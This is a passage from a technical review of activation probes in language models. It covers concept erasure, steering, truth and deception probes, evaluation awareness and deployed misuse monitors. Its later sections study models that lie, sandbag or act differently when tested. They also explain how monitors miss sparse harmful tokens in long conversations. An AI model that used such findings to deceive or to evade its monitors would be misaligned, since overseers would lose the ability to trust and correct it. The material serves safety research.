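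When the words were hidden, removing information about their broad part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with content words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". These errors fit a loss of part-of-speech information better than they fit general damage to the model.

Elazar and colleagues checked whether INLP had removed more than the intended property by giving the edited model the correct label as an extra input and retraining its last step. With the words visible, accuracy rose to 97% for the broad part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations. INLP had removed 738 of the 768 dimensions for grammatical relations, so it had evidently deleted other useful information.

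### Erasing with a single formula

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference between the class means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the remaining structure less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues explained why in *LEACE* (2023), proving that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

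The reason is that a linear classifier's average score for a class depends only on the class mean. With a convex loss, replacing every activation by its class mean can't make the classifier's average loss worse. If the means are all equal, the classifier then sees the same vector every time and can do no better than a constant. For two classes, with mean difference $\delta$, overall mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the smallest edit that equalises the means is

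$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction uses the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ to estimate how much of the property an activation contains. The formula then subtracts that amount along $\delta$. In the example, the weights $(1,-1)$ give $t$, and subtracting $t$ along $(1,0)$ leaves $(f, f)$, which removes truth and keeps $f$. Removing a property with $k$ classes takes at most $k-1$ directions, so BERT's 41 grammatical relations would need at most 40 instead of 738.

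Like INLP, LEACE can miss nonlinearly encoded information. In the four-point example, both class means are already $(0,0)$, so LEACE would change nothing and a nonlinear probe could still predict the label.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends projection to nonlinear probes. Its method moves each activation along the gradient of the probe's score, the direction in which the score rises fastest, until a linear approximation of the score reaches zero. For a linear probe, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the method reduces to the projection in INLP. The gradient of an MLP varies between activations, so no single matrix describes the removal.

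### Steering along a probe's direction

Steering increases a property, rather than removing it, by adding a vector $v$ to the activation $h$. The new activation is $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A probe's weights are an obvious choice for $v$, but the best weights for classifying may not be the best direction for steering.

In the example of true and false statements, adding $(1,0)$ raises $t$ by 1 and leaves $f$ unchanged. Adding the classifier's weights, $(1,-1)$, raises $t$ by 2 but also lowers $f$ by 1. The negative weight cancels $f$ in the classifier's output, but adding that weight to the activation lowers $f$. LEACE avoids this problem by using $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ to read the activation and changing the activation along $\delta$.

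The effect of steering also depends on how later layers use the activation. If a later step computes $u\cdot h$, adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes the result by $\alpha\,u\cdot v$. For a given length of $v$, the change is greatest when $v$ points along $u$. Training a probe doesn't identify $u$, so steering along an accurate probe's direction can still have a weak effect. The strongest steering direction can also have side effects on other features.

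### Linear and MLP probes for persona subspaces

Adding a fixed vector has another limitation, which is that it has the same size whether a trait is already strong or barely present. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, scale a trait instead. They define a persona as an instruction about style, identity or behaviour, such as using emoji or answering only in Chinese. They collected average activations for mathematics problems with and without each instruction, and used INLP to split the activation space into a persona part and a content part. They then set

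$$h' = h_{\text{content}} + \beta\,h_{\text{persona}}$$

so that $\beta = 1$ changes nothing, $\beta = 0$ removes the persona part, and larger values amplify it. At layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, the persona parts had between 18 and 23 dimensions.

Scaling the emoji persona down lowered its score by 54%, and scaling it up raised it by 71%. Subtracting the difference of means lowered the score by 17%, and adding it raised the score by 30%. But subtracting the difference of means suppressed capital letters and Chinese more strongly than scaling did. The two methods differ in both the number of directions and the editing rule, so it is unclear which one helped. Scaling a single difference-of-means direction would separate the two effects.

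When Malik and ElSherief extracted the subspaces with a one-layer MLP instead of logistic regression, the range of control on Llama was similar for most personas, except that the MLP version did about 50% better at amplifying Chinese. They conclude that the method generalises beyond linear probes and that the MLP version has much the same strengths and weaknesses as the linear one.

Yet the linear version left persona information in the content part. New linear probes scored 49–55% on it, close to chance, but MLPs scored 63–77% and another type of nonlinear classifier scored 73–79%. Either the leftover information has little influence on the outputs, or the MLP extraction mostly found the same directions as the linear one. The leftover signal may also have little to do with behaviour, because each persona's training prompts differed from the neutral prompts by a fixed instruction, and a nonlinear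 probe could succeed by recognising its wording.

Adding the emoji directions one at a time gives some idea of how many matter. The first alone gave an average of 9.5 emoji per answer, and the full set gave 13.5. Malik and ElSherief found that the later directions also erased information about content, much as INLP removed $f$ in the example.

### Four claims behind one probe score

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, argue that people often read four separate claims into a successful probe. They call these claims decodability (a concept can be decoded), shape (its values form a particular shape), ownership (the shape belongs to this concept and not to a related one) and causal use (the model's output depends on the shape).

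Kumar and colleagues tested each claim on three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B, using problems that asked the model to add or multiply two numbers between 0 and 99. They kept only the problems that the model answered correctly. They took activations at five layers from the equals sign at the end of the prompt. The 108 concepts included the digits of the two numbers, the carries and the digits of the answer. They ran every analysis on three versions of the activations: unaltered, with the output direction of the answer removed, and rescaled to equal length. A "cell" is one combination of model, task, layer, concept and version.

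**Decodability.** For each value of a concept, they averaged the activations and found the directions along which these averages varied most. They kept a direction if the averages varied more along it than in 99% of 1,000 random shufflings of the labels, and counted a cell as decodable if it had at least one such direction. This test is easy to pass, and only 20 of the 1,465 unaltered cells with enough data failed it. For most pairs of concepts, the directions also overlapped more than expected by chance.

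Within these directions, they compared a smooth curve with six named shapes, using a Bayesian score that rewarded good fit and penalised unnecessary flexibility. On a circle of digits, for example, 9 would be next to 0. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the value, scored best in 1,208 of 1,457 cells, and a torus, which combines two circles, scored best in 230.

The ownership test projected out the directions of related concepts, listed in advance, and fitted the shape again. A concept is said to own its shape if the shape's advantage over the smooth curve grows after the removal, and to inherit it otherwise. The units digit of the answer inherited its shape in all 30 cells tested, as expected, because it depends on the units digits of the factors. For example, in $23\times17 = 391$, the final 1 follows from $3\times7 = 21$.

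**Causal use.** They replaced the part of an activation along the shape's directions with its average:

$$h' = h - QQ^\top(h-\bar h)$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, at most five of them. They repeated this with random subspaces of the same size. The output counts as dependent on the shape if the raw score of the correct answer changes by at least 0.5 beyond the average change for the random subspaces. In a separate test, called patching, they inserted the corresponding part of another problem's activation.

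| Claim | Cells that passed |
|---|---|
| Decodability | 1,445 of 1,620 (89%) |
| Shape, at the strictest standard | 419 of 1,330 (32%) |
| Ownership | 253 of 1,330 (19%) |
| Causal use | about 42% of 1,330 |
| All four | 46 of 1,330 (3%) |

The decodability count covers only the unaltered activations, while the other rows pool all three versions and include only concepts with a list of related ones, so the rows are not successive stages of one funnel. The 3% is also a poor estimate of how often a model uses what a probe finds, since a cell can fail because its shape is inherited or doesn't meet the strictest standard. The 42% is a more direct measure, and it was almost the same for owned shapes (41%) and inherited ones (42%). The ownership rule is also strict, because it classifies a shape as inherited if removing related concepts weakens its advantage at all, even when the shape still fits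 far better than the smooth curve.

Ablating all the directions that a probe found, typically nine, lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Ablating only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. One case that passed every test was the sum of the tens digits in GPT-J addition at layer 20, where accuracy fell by 56.6 and 35.5 points respectively. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has a code for the sum that the two digits don't account for, and that its output depends on this code.

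### How interventions can mislead

An edit can push a model into states it never reaches on its own. Suppose one coordinate contains a property that no later layer uses, while another is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Ordinary activations are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and a probe with weights $(1,1)$ classifies them perfectly. Patching the activation $(-1,0)$ along the probe's direction, with $(1,0)$ as the donor, produces $(0,1)$. The output now changes, although the model never uses the property. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with random subspaces do not rule out such dormant pathways. Their random subspaces also contained far less of the activations' variance than the subspaces they were compared with, so removing them disturbed the activations less.

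Correlated features cause a different problem, which a better eraser cannot fully solve. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied it in image models, with chest X-rays as one example. Patients with a chest tube are more likely to have a collapsed lung. Suppose an edit hides the tube within each diagnosis, so that the average embedding is $m_1$ for patients with a collapsed lung and $m_0$ for those without, whether or not they have a tube. Across all patients, the averages with and without a tube then differ by

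$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $\beta$ is the difference in the rate of collapsed lungs between patients with and without a tube. LEACE requires this difference to be zero. As $\beta$ isn't zero, $m_1$ and $m_0$ would have to be equal, which would erase the linear signal for the diagnosis. An eraser that hides the tube across all patients must therefore either destroy that signal or leave the tube readable within a diagnosis. The algebra is the same for language models. If grammatical subjects are usually nouns, a loss of accuracy after removing one property could come from damage to the other.

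A null effect is ambiguous too, because the model may have another copy of the property. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, later layers largely recovered it, and probe accuracy in those layers was only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. In the arithmetic study, ablation at the earliest layer changed accuracy by less than two points for every model and task, while ablation at the middle layer of GPT-J lowered addition accuracy by 53 points. The ablations changed only the activations at the equals sign, so attention in later layers could still copy the numbers from earlier tokens.

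Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. This removes linear copies as later layers rebuild them, but a nonlinear copy, like the one an MLP used to recover gender from GloVe, could still influence the output.

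## Transfer tests: truth and deception probes outside their training data

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from its training dataset. In use, the probe is applied to texts with different topics, styles and sources, where a shortcut that worked on the original dataset may fail. Transfer tests check for such failures by taking the training and test data from different distributions. Researchers have argued over these tests for truth and deception probes since 2023, because a probe that transferred well could work as a lie detector.

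A lie involves the truth of a statement, the speaker's belief about it and the speaker's intention, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which is false. If the model's activations also represent Sydney as the capital, and its other answers are consistent with that, then in a loose sense the model believes the statement and has made an honest mistake. It intends to deceive only if it represents Canberra as the capital and names Sydney to mislead the user. Labels for truth, belief and intention can agree on every training example and still differ on the inputs where the probe is later used.

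### New topics and negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. The labels record whether each sentence is true. The model only reads the sentences in this test, so it has no opportunity to lie, despite the paper's title.

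The probe was an MLP with three hidden layers. It was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. On OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Meta, the probe averaged 71% accuracy at the best layer, with 61% on animals and 81% on cities. The same network trained on BERT's sentence embeddings reached 54%. On Llama-2 7B, the probe averaged 83%.

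All the training sentences were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, inserted "not" into the sentences, which reverses their truth value, and found that the probe failed on the results. They concluded that it had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

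*The Geometry of Truth* reports that linear probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic transferred to other topics and to new kinds of statement. Probes trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones. The paper also argues, based partly on intervention experiments, that the difference of means identifies the truth direction better than other linear probes do.

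Classifiers that see only the wording of statements can score below chance on these tests, so chance is not always the right baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained such classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. A tree-based classifier trained on statements about cities was 35% accurate on their negated versions, because it had memorised which city went with which country, and the word "not" reverses the label of every such pair. A linear classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong. A probe that scores 50% on such a test may therefore have picked up something besides the wording.

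### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let the polarity $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ also does this for affirmative statements, but for negated ones it points the opposite way.

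Take $\mu = (0,0)$, $t_G = (1,0)$ and $t_P = (0,2)$. The average true affirmative statement is at $(1,2)$ and the average false one at $(-1,-2)$, so a difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along $(1,2)$. The last two columns compare its scores with those of a probe that points along $t_G$:

| Statement | Activation | Score along $(1,2)$ | Score along $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
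| Paris is in France (true) | $(1,2)$ | $5$ | $1$ |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | $(-1,-2)$ | $-5$ | $-1$ |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | $(1,-2)$ | $-3$ | $1$ |
| Paris is not in France (false) | $(-1,2)$ | $3$ | $-1$ |

The naive probe gets both negated statements wrong. In general it points along $t_G + t_P$, and its score for a negated statement is

$$\tau\,(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

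It therefore reverses true and false if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, and does no better than chance if the two have equal length. Llama 3 8B seems close to the equal case, since Bürger and colleagues found that its affirmative truth direction did not separate true from false negated statements. If each class has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the $t_P$ terms cancel in the class means and the difference of means points along $t_G$.

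At layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, scores along $t_G$ separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98. The direction also transferred to German sentences and to statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. A detector that used both the truth and polarity directions was 94% accurate on simple factual statements. It was equally accurate on lies that the model told when given a scenario, where the labels are closer to labels of deception.

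Truth directions are not fully universal. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that they appear in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. A simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the directions and how well they transferred. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier.

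### Style, specialty and corpus in medical questions

By 2026 some papers described a stable truth direction, while others, such as *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), argued that truth probes depend on a superficial resemblance between test and training statements. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) point out that switching to a new dataset changes the writing style, the topics and how the wrong answers are constructed all at once. They set out to change one of these at a time.

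The test used 500 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each paired with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's abbreviated notes and casual internet writing. Four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters then received each text, followed by a "Yes" or "No" question about whether the answer was medically correct. A logistic regression probe read the activations at the last token of that question. The labels record whether the answer matches the exam's key, not whether the model believes it.

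Mishra and colleagues trained the main probe on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on all four versions of the other 100. To test transfer between specialties, they trained on questions from seven of fifteen specialties and tested on the other eight. To test a change of corpus, they applied the main probe without retraining to MedMCQA, which contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The first column of results gives the AUROC on new questions in the textbook style, and the others give the change in AUROC:

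| Model | Textbook style | New style | New specialty | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.733 | −0.064 | −0.053 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.768 | −0.085 | −0.010 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.795 | −0.126 | −0.016 | −0.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.802 | −0.104 | −0.045 | −0.20 |
| Average | 0.775 | −0.095 | −0.031 | −0.21 |

The average probe started only 0.275 above the chance level of 0.5 and lost about a third of that margin when the style changed, so Mishra and colleagues are generous in describing the truth direction as largely robust to style. On MedMCQA, the average probe lost about three-quarters of the margin.

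The contrast between style and corpus also depends on the choice of layer. The main style result uses the best layer for each style, chosen on the test questions, while the corpus tests use one fixed layer. The loss from a new style ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 across three rules for choosing the layer. On MMLU-medical, a third set of exam questions, the fixed probe lost 0.12, within that range. Only the drop on MedMCQA is clearly larger than the effect of style.

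The format of the MedMCQA questions does not explain that drop. When Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of them in MedQA's format without changing the answers, the AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals. By elimination, they suspect that the drop comes from how exam writers constructed the wrong answers, though they did not test this directly. The models may also know fewer of the MedMCQA answers, in which case their beliefs would differ from the truth more often on that dataset.

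Training on all four styles raised the AUROC by 0.061 on average on the three styles other than textbook prose, and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook prose. The probes also transferred to 84 questions that patients had posted on a forum, but mainly on the larger models. The AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen and 0.680 for Llama, against 0.606 and 0.542 for the two Gemma models. Negation was still a problem three years after Levinstein and Herrmann, since the probes systematically rejected correct sentences that contained a negation.

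A probe that keeps most of its ranking ability can still need a new threshold. For one model, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. The outputs were also poor probability estimates, differing from the observed share of correct answers by 0.34 on average. Platt scaling, a standard correction fitted on separate examples, reduced the average difference to 0.135.

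### Probe types on the medical questions

An MLP with 128 hidden units had an AUROC 0.037 higher on average than logistic regression on the same layer and training examples. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is mostly linear. But they note that overlapping intervals do not show that two probes are equally good. The intervals for logistic regression were about 0.12 wide, and with only 800 training examples, an MLP had little chance to show a larger advantage. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four types of probe on true and false statements and found MLPs less accurate than logistic regression. Neither study gives much reason to expect a nonlinear probe to solve the transfer problem.

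The difference-of-means probe's score fell less than logistic regression's when the style changed (0.075 against 0.095), and it was 0.070 higher on clinical notes, the hardest style. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to logistic regression's penalty for large weights, which they think makes the probe too specific to textbook prose. Another possible reason is that logistic regression's weights cancel the features that interfere in textbook prose, as in the earlier example of true and false statements, but different features may interfere in clinical notes.

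Mishra and colleagues also used the probability the model gave to "Yes" as a detector. It did not clearly beat any of the probes, but on the two larger models its AUROC was less than 0.01 away from theirs. The probes read the position just before the model's answer, so much of what they detect could be the answer the model is about to give.

### Truth, output and instructions to deceive

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses this ambiguity. If a model answers truthfully throughout the training data, the correct answer and the model's upcoming answer are the same in every example, so no amount of such data can show which of them the probe has learned. If the model then always lies in the test data, a probe for the correct answer would still be right, but a probe for the upcoming answer would be wrong every time. In the paper's experiments, a probe fitted to mixed contexts recovered the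 correct answer perfectly from the same activations, so such a failure does not mean that the activations have lost this information.

A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, instead trained probes on instructions to deceive. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) describe and reuse the design in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. In each training pair, the assistant's reply is the same true fact, cut off five words before its end. The system prompt, which sets the model's role, calls the assistant honest in one version and deceptive in the other. The probe reads activations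 only at the reply's tokens, not at the words "honest" and "deceptive", but attention can still carry information about those words into the reply. The label records which instruction the model received, not whether the model intended to deceive.

The tests label different things again:

| Dataset | Same in both versions | Different | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs (training) | The fact and the question | The assistant's role | An instruction to deceive |
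| AI Liar | The question and the answer | The situation | Whether the answer is deceptive in that situation |
| Roleplaying | The situation and the question | The answer | Whether the answer is deceptive |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested their probes on a model that conceals insider trading and on one that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a safety test. Haralambiev (2026) reports in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that they used Llama 3.3 70B and that their AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. Haralambiev argues that such probes depend on a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does, so they may miss a model that represents its harmful conduct as right.

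### Ranking probes by transfer

Bajwa and Poesio judged probes mainly by how well they did on different data. They used Llama 3.1 8B and compared the difference of means with logistic regression. They applied each either to the last token or to every token, averaging the scores, and added a version of logistic regression that learns through attention how much weight to give each token. Besides deception, they probed for high-stakes situations and for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false claim. The best probes and their AUROCs were:

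| Property | Held-out data from the training set | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Three probes at 1.000 | AI Liar: difference of means, averaged, 0.992 |
| | | Roleplaying: logistic regression, averaged, 0.706 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression with attention, 0.996 | Real conversations: logistic regression, averaged, 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token, 0.976 | Arithmetic claims: the same probe, 0.879 |

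Three deception probes scored perfectly on the ordinary test, so its results can't be used to rank them. A different probe scored highest on each of the two transfer tests, AI Liar and Roleplaying. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the system prompt changes and the reply stays the same. The near-perfect score there is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects lies, and the test has only 54 examples. In Roleplaying, where the reply changes and the system prompt does not, no probe scored above 0.706.

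On the same Roleplaying test, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.964. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap to model size. In *The Geometry of Truth*, too, the difference of means classified worse than logistic regression on a 7-billion-parameter model but about as well on larger ones. However, the two deception studies also used different methods to choose which layers to probe, and Bajwa and Poesio did not run their own probes on a larger model.

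The ranking was different in the steering tests. Adding the difference-of-means direction had the largest effect on whether the model judged a dialogue to be deceptive, while adding the logistic regression direction barely changed that judgement, or changed it the wrong way on AI Liar. Even the difference-of-means direction hardly changed how deceptive the model's own replies were, as scored by a separate model.

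### Why deception probes transfer unevenly

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found evidence that deception probes detect the prompt. Its probes flagged a model instructed to deceive whether or not the deception succeeded, so they could not distinguish a lie from an attempt that ended in a correct answer. They could still be useful for flagging instructions to deceive. The probes also failed after small changes in style, but probes trained on four styles transferred to new ones, much as training on several styles helped the medical probes.

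*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompts in their training data explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, much more than the rest of the training data, the layer or the rule for combining tokens. The best single probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing a different probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but this is an upper limit because the test results were used to choose the probes. On synthetic data, choosing the probe based only on the type of deception also often beat the baseline.

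A probe can also transfer badly because it gives weight to the wrong directions in activation space. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on only a few principal components of the training activations. With the right components, probes on Llama 3.1 8B did almost as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

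Finding the right components normally requires labels from the new dataset. Yoo and Skapars instead had a language model compare the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and judge whether the contrast looked like deception. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best possible choice of components on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging. The components that transferred seemed to capture the contrast more abstractly, while the ordinary probe relied on surface features of its training texts.

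### Trained-in lies and agents

Most of these datasets contain lies that someone wrote or asked for. *Did you lie* compares them with lies that come from training. Its researchers trained 13 reasoning models to give false answers and checked, partly by reading their written reasoning, that they believed something else. The resulting labels are therefore closer to the definition of a lie than labels based on whether a statement is true or on what the model was instructed to do. Detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lies, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities, including the Apollo probe, did much worse on lies produced by training. The researchers conclude that existing lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about whether a model is lying.

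A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its false-alarm rate is kept low enough to monitor an agent that takes many steps. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on records of agents at work, with labels for whether the agent had falsified something. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that falsely flagged 2% of neutral steps, or one in 50 on average, it caught 56.8% of the records with falsification. At a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

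The agents in those records were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the records afterwards. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification that GLM-4.7-Flash represents when it reads the record, and cannot have detected Gemini's intentions. Detecting those signs may be enough for an audit, but it provides little evidence about what the agent believed.

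### Evaluation awareness

All of these tests become harder to interpret if a model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. Asking the model whether it is being tested also reveals the test, so in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for the distinction in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B.

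Nguyen and colleagues' most useful training set contained questions such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, each followed by "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. The probe was the difference between the average activations for the two answers. On a benchmark of test and deployment prompts, it had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. The probe's score is somewhat inflated because they had used the same benchmark to choose among 80 layers.

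Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to datasets for testing deception. It classified 37% of the AI Liar prompts as test-like, 81% of the Roleplaying prompts, 94% of the sandbagging prompts and all the insider-trading prompts. They suggest that these datasets already look artificial to models. But the benchmark's labels are based on where a prompt came from, not on whether the model represented it as a test. Prompts that the probe classified as tests also tended to have more structure and formatting, and it misclassified some mathematics questions from users as tests.

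*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested linear probes for evaluation awareness on Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts rewritten so that the format no longer matched the context. The probes followed the format more than the context, and the paper warns that they could lead people to overestimate how well a model understands its situation. This does not show that models lack evaluation awareness, since the study used one fairly small model and no nonlinear probes.

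Interventions gave little support to the original probe either. When Nguyen and colleagues told the model to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest real deployment recovered 83%. The model's behaviour depended on cues about its situation, but the probe's direction had little effect on it.

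*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) labelled prompts by whether a specially built model would output a marker, rather than by where the prompts came from. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions derived from contrasting pairs of texts, the method used by Nguyen and colleagues, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these directions scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems but below chance on a collection of real user conversations.

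## Deployed monitors: reading whole conversations with a probe

Most of the truth and deception probes above read a single statement or a short reply. A company that monitors a language model needs one verdict on a whole conversation, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long and contain only one harmful sentence. Kramár and colleagues report that Google uses probes in public versions of its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with probes that flag possible misuse while the model is writing, according to Fortune (2026). Cyber Security News reports six new probes for cybersecurity.

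### Aggregation rules

A probe can score every token, so a monitor needs an aggregation rule to turn these scores into one score for the text. Let $s_j = w\cdot h_j + b$ be a linear probe's score for token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens. The simplest rules are:

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$ |
| Maximum | $\max_j\, s_j$ |
| Last token | $s_n$ |
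| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_t\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} s_{t+k}$ |

The last rule averages the scores in every run of $T$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

With a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring the average. With a nonlinear probe, the order matters. In the earlier four-point example, tokens at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are both positive because the product of their coordinates is 1. Averaging their activations first gives $(0,0)$, where the product is 0, so the signal is lost.

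An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token:

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j\,(v\cdot h_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{q\cdot h_k}}$$

The vector $v$ determines each token's score and the vector $q$ determines its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A monitor can update the weighted average score as each token arrives by keeping running sums of the numerator and denominator, so the total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

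Kramár and colleagues introduced another rule, MultiMax. They pass each activation through a small MLP to get a vector $y_j$, score it with several vectors $v_1,\dots,v_H$ called heads, and add up the highest score that each head gives to any token:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{H}\max_j\,(v_i\cdot y_j)$$

### Ten harmful tokens among 100,000

Suppose a probe gives harmful tokens a score of 8 and harmless ones a score of −2, and flags a text if the total score is above 0. A text of 100,000 tokens contains ten harmful tokens in a row. The mean is

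$$\frac{10\times 8 + 99{,}990\times(-2)}{100{,}000} = -1.999$$

compared with −2 for a text with no harmful tokens. Ordinary texts will differ from each other by far more than 0.001, so no threshold on the mean can find the harmful passage. The maximum is 8, however long the text is.

An attention probe that does well on short texts can still miss a few harmful tokens in a long one. Suppose it gives each harmful token $e^6 \approx 403$ times the weight of a harmless one. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ten harmful tokens get 80% of the total weight and the score is about 6.0. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the same ten get only 3.9%, and the score falls to −1.6. To reach half the total weight there, each harmful token would need 9,999 times the weight of a harmless one, and training on short texts does little to produce such an extreme ratio.

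The maximum has the opposite weakness. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 also gets a score of 8, perhaps the word "exploit" in a bug report. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that a harmless text contains at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^n$$

If a monitor flags a text whenever the probe flags any token, and the probe has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly flagging each token, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless text is 1% at 1,000 tokens, 63% at 100,000 and over 99.99% at a million. A probe that makes very few mistakes per token can therefore wrongly flag almost every long text.

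A rolling mean filters out isolated errors but can miss scattered harmful tokens. With a window of ten tokens, a single mistaken score of 8 among scores of −2 gives an average of −1, which is below the threshold, while the ten consecutive harmful tokens average 8. If the harmful tokens were spread far apart, each window would contain at most one of them, and its average would stay below the threshold.

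### High-stakes conversations

The best rule depends on whether the evidence lies in a few words or in the whole conversation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, where the evidence lies in the whole conversation. They defined a conversation as high-stakes if it indicates that the model's outputs could have serious real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. Their probes read activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They chose this layer by cross-validation with an early version of the probe.

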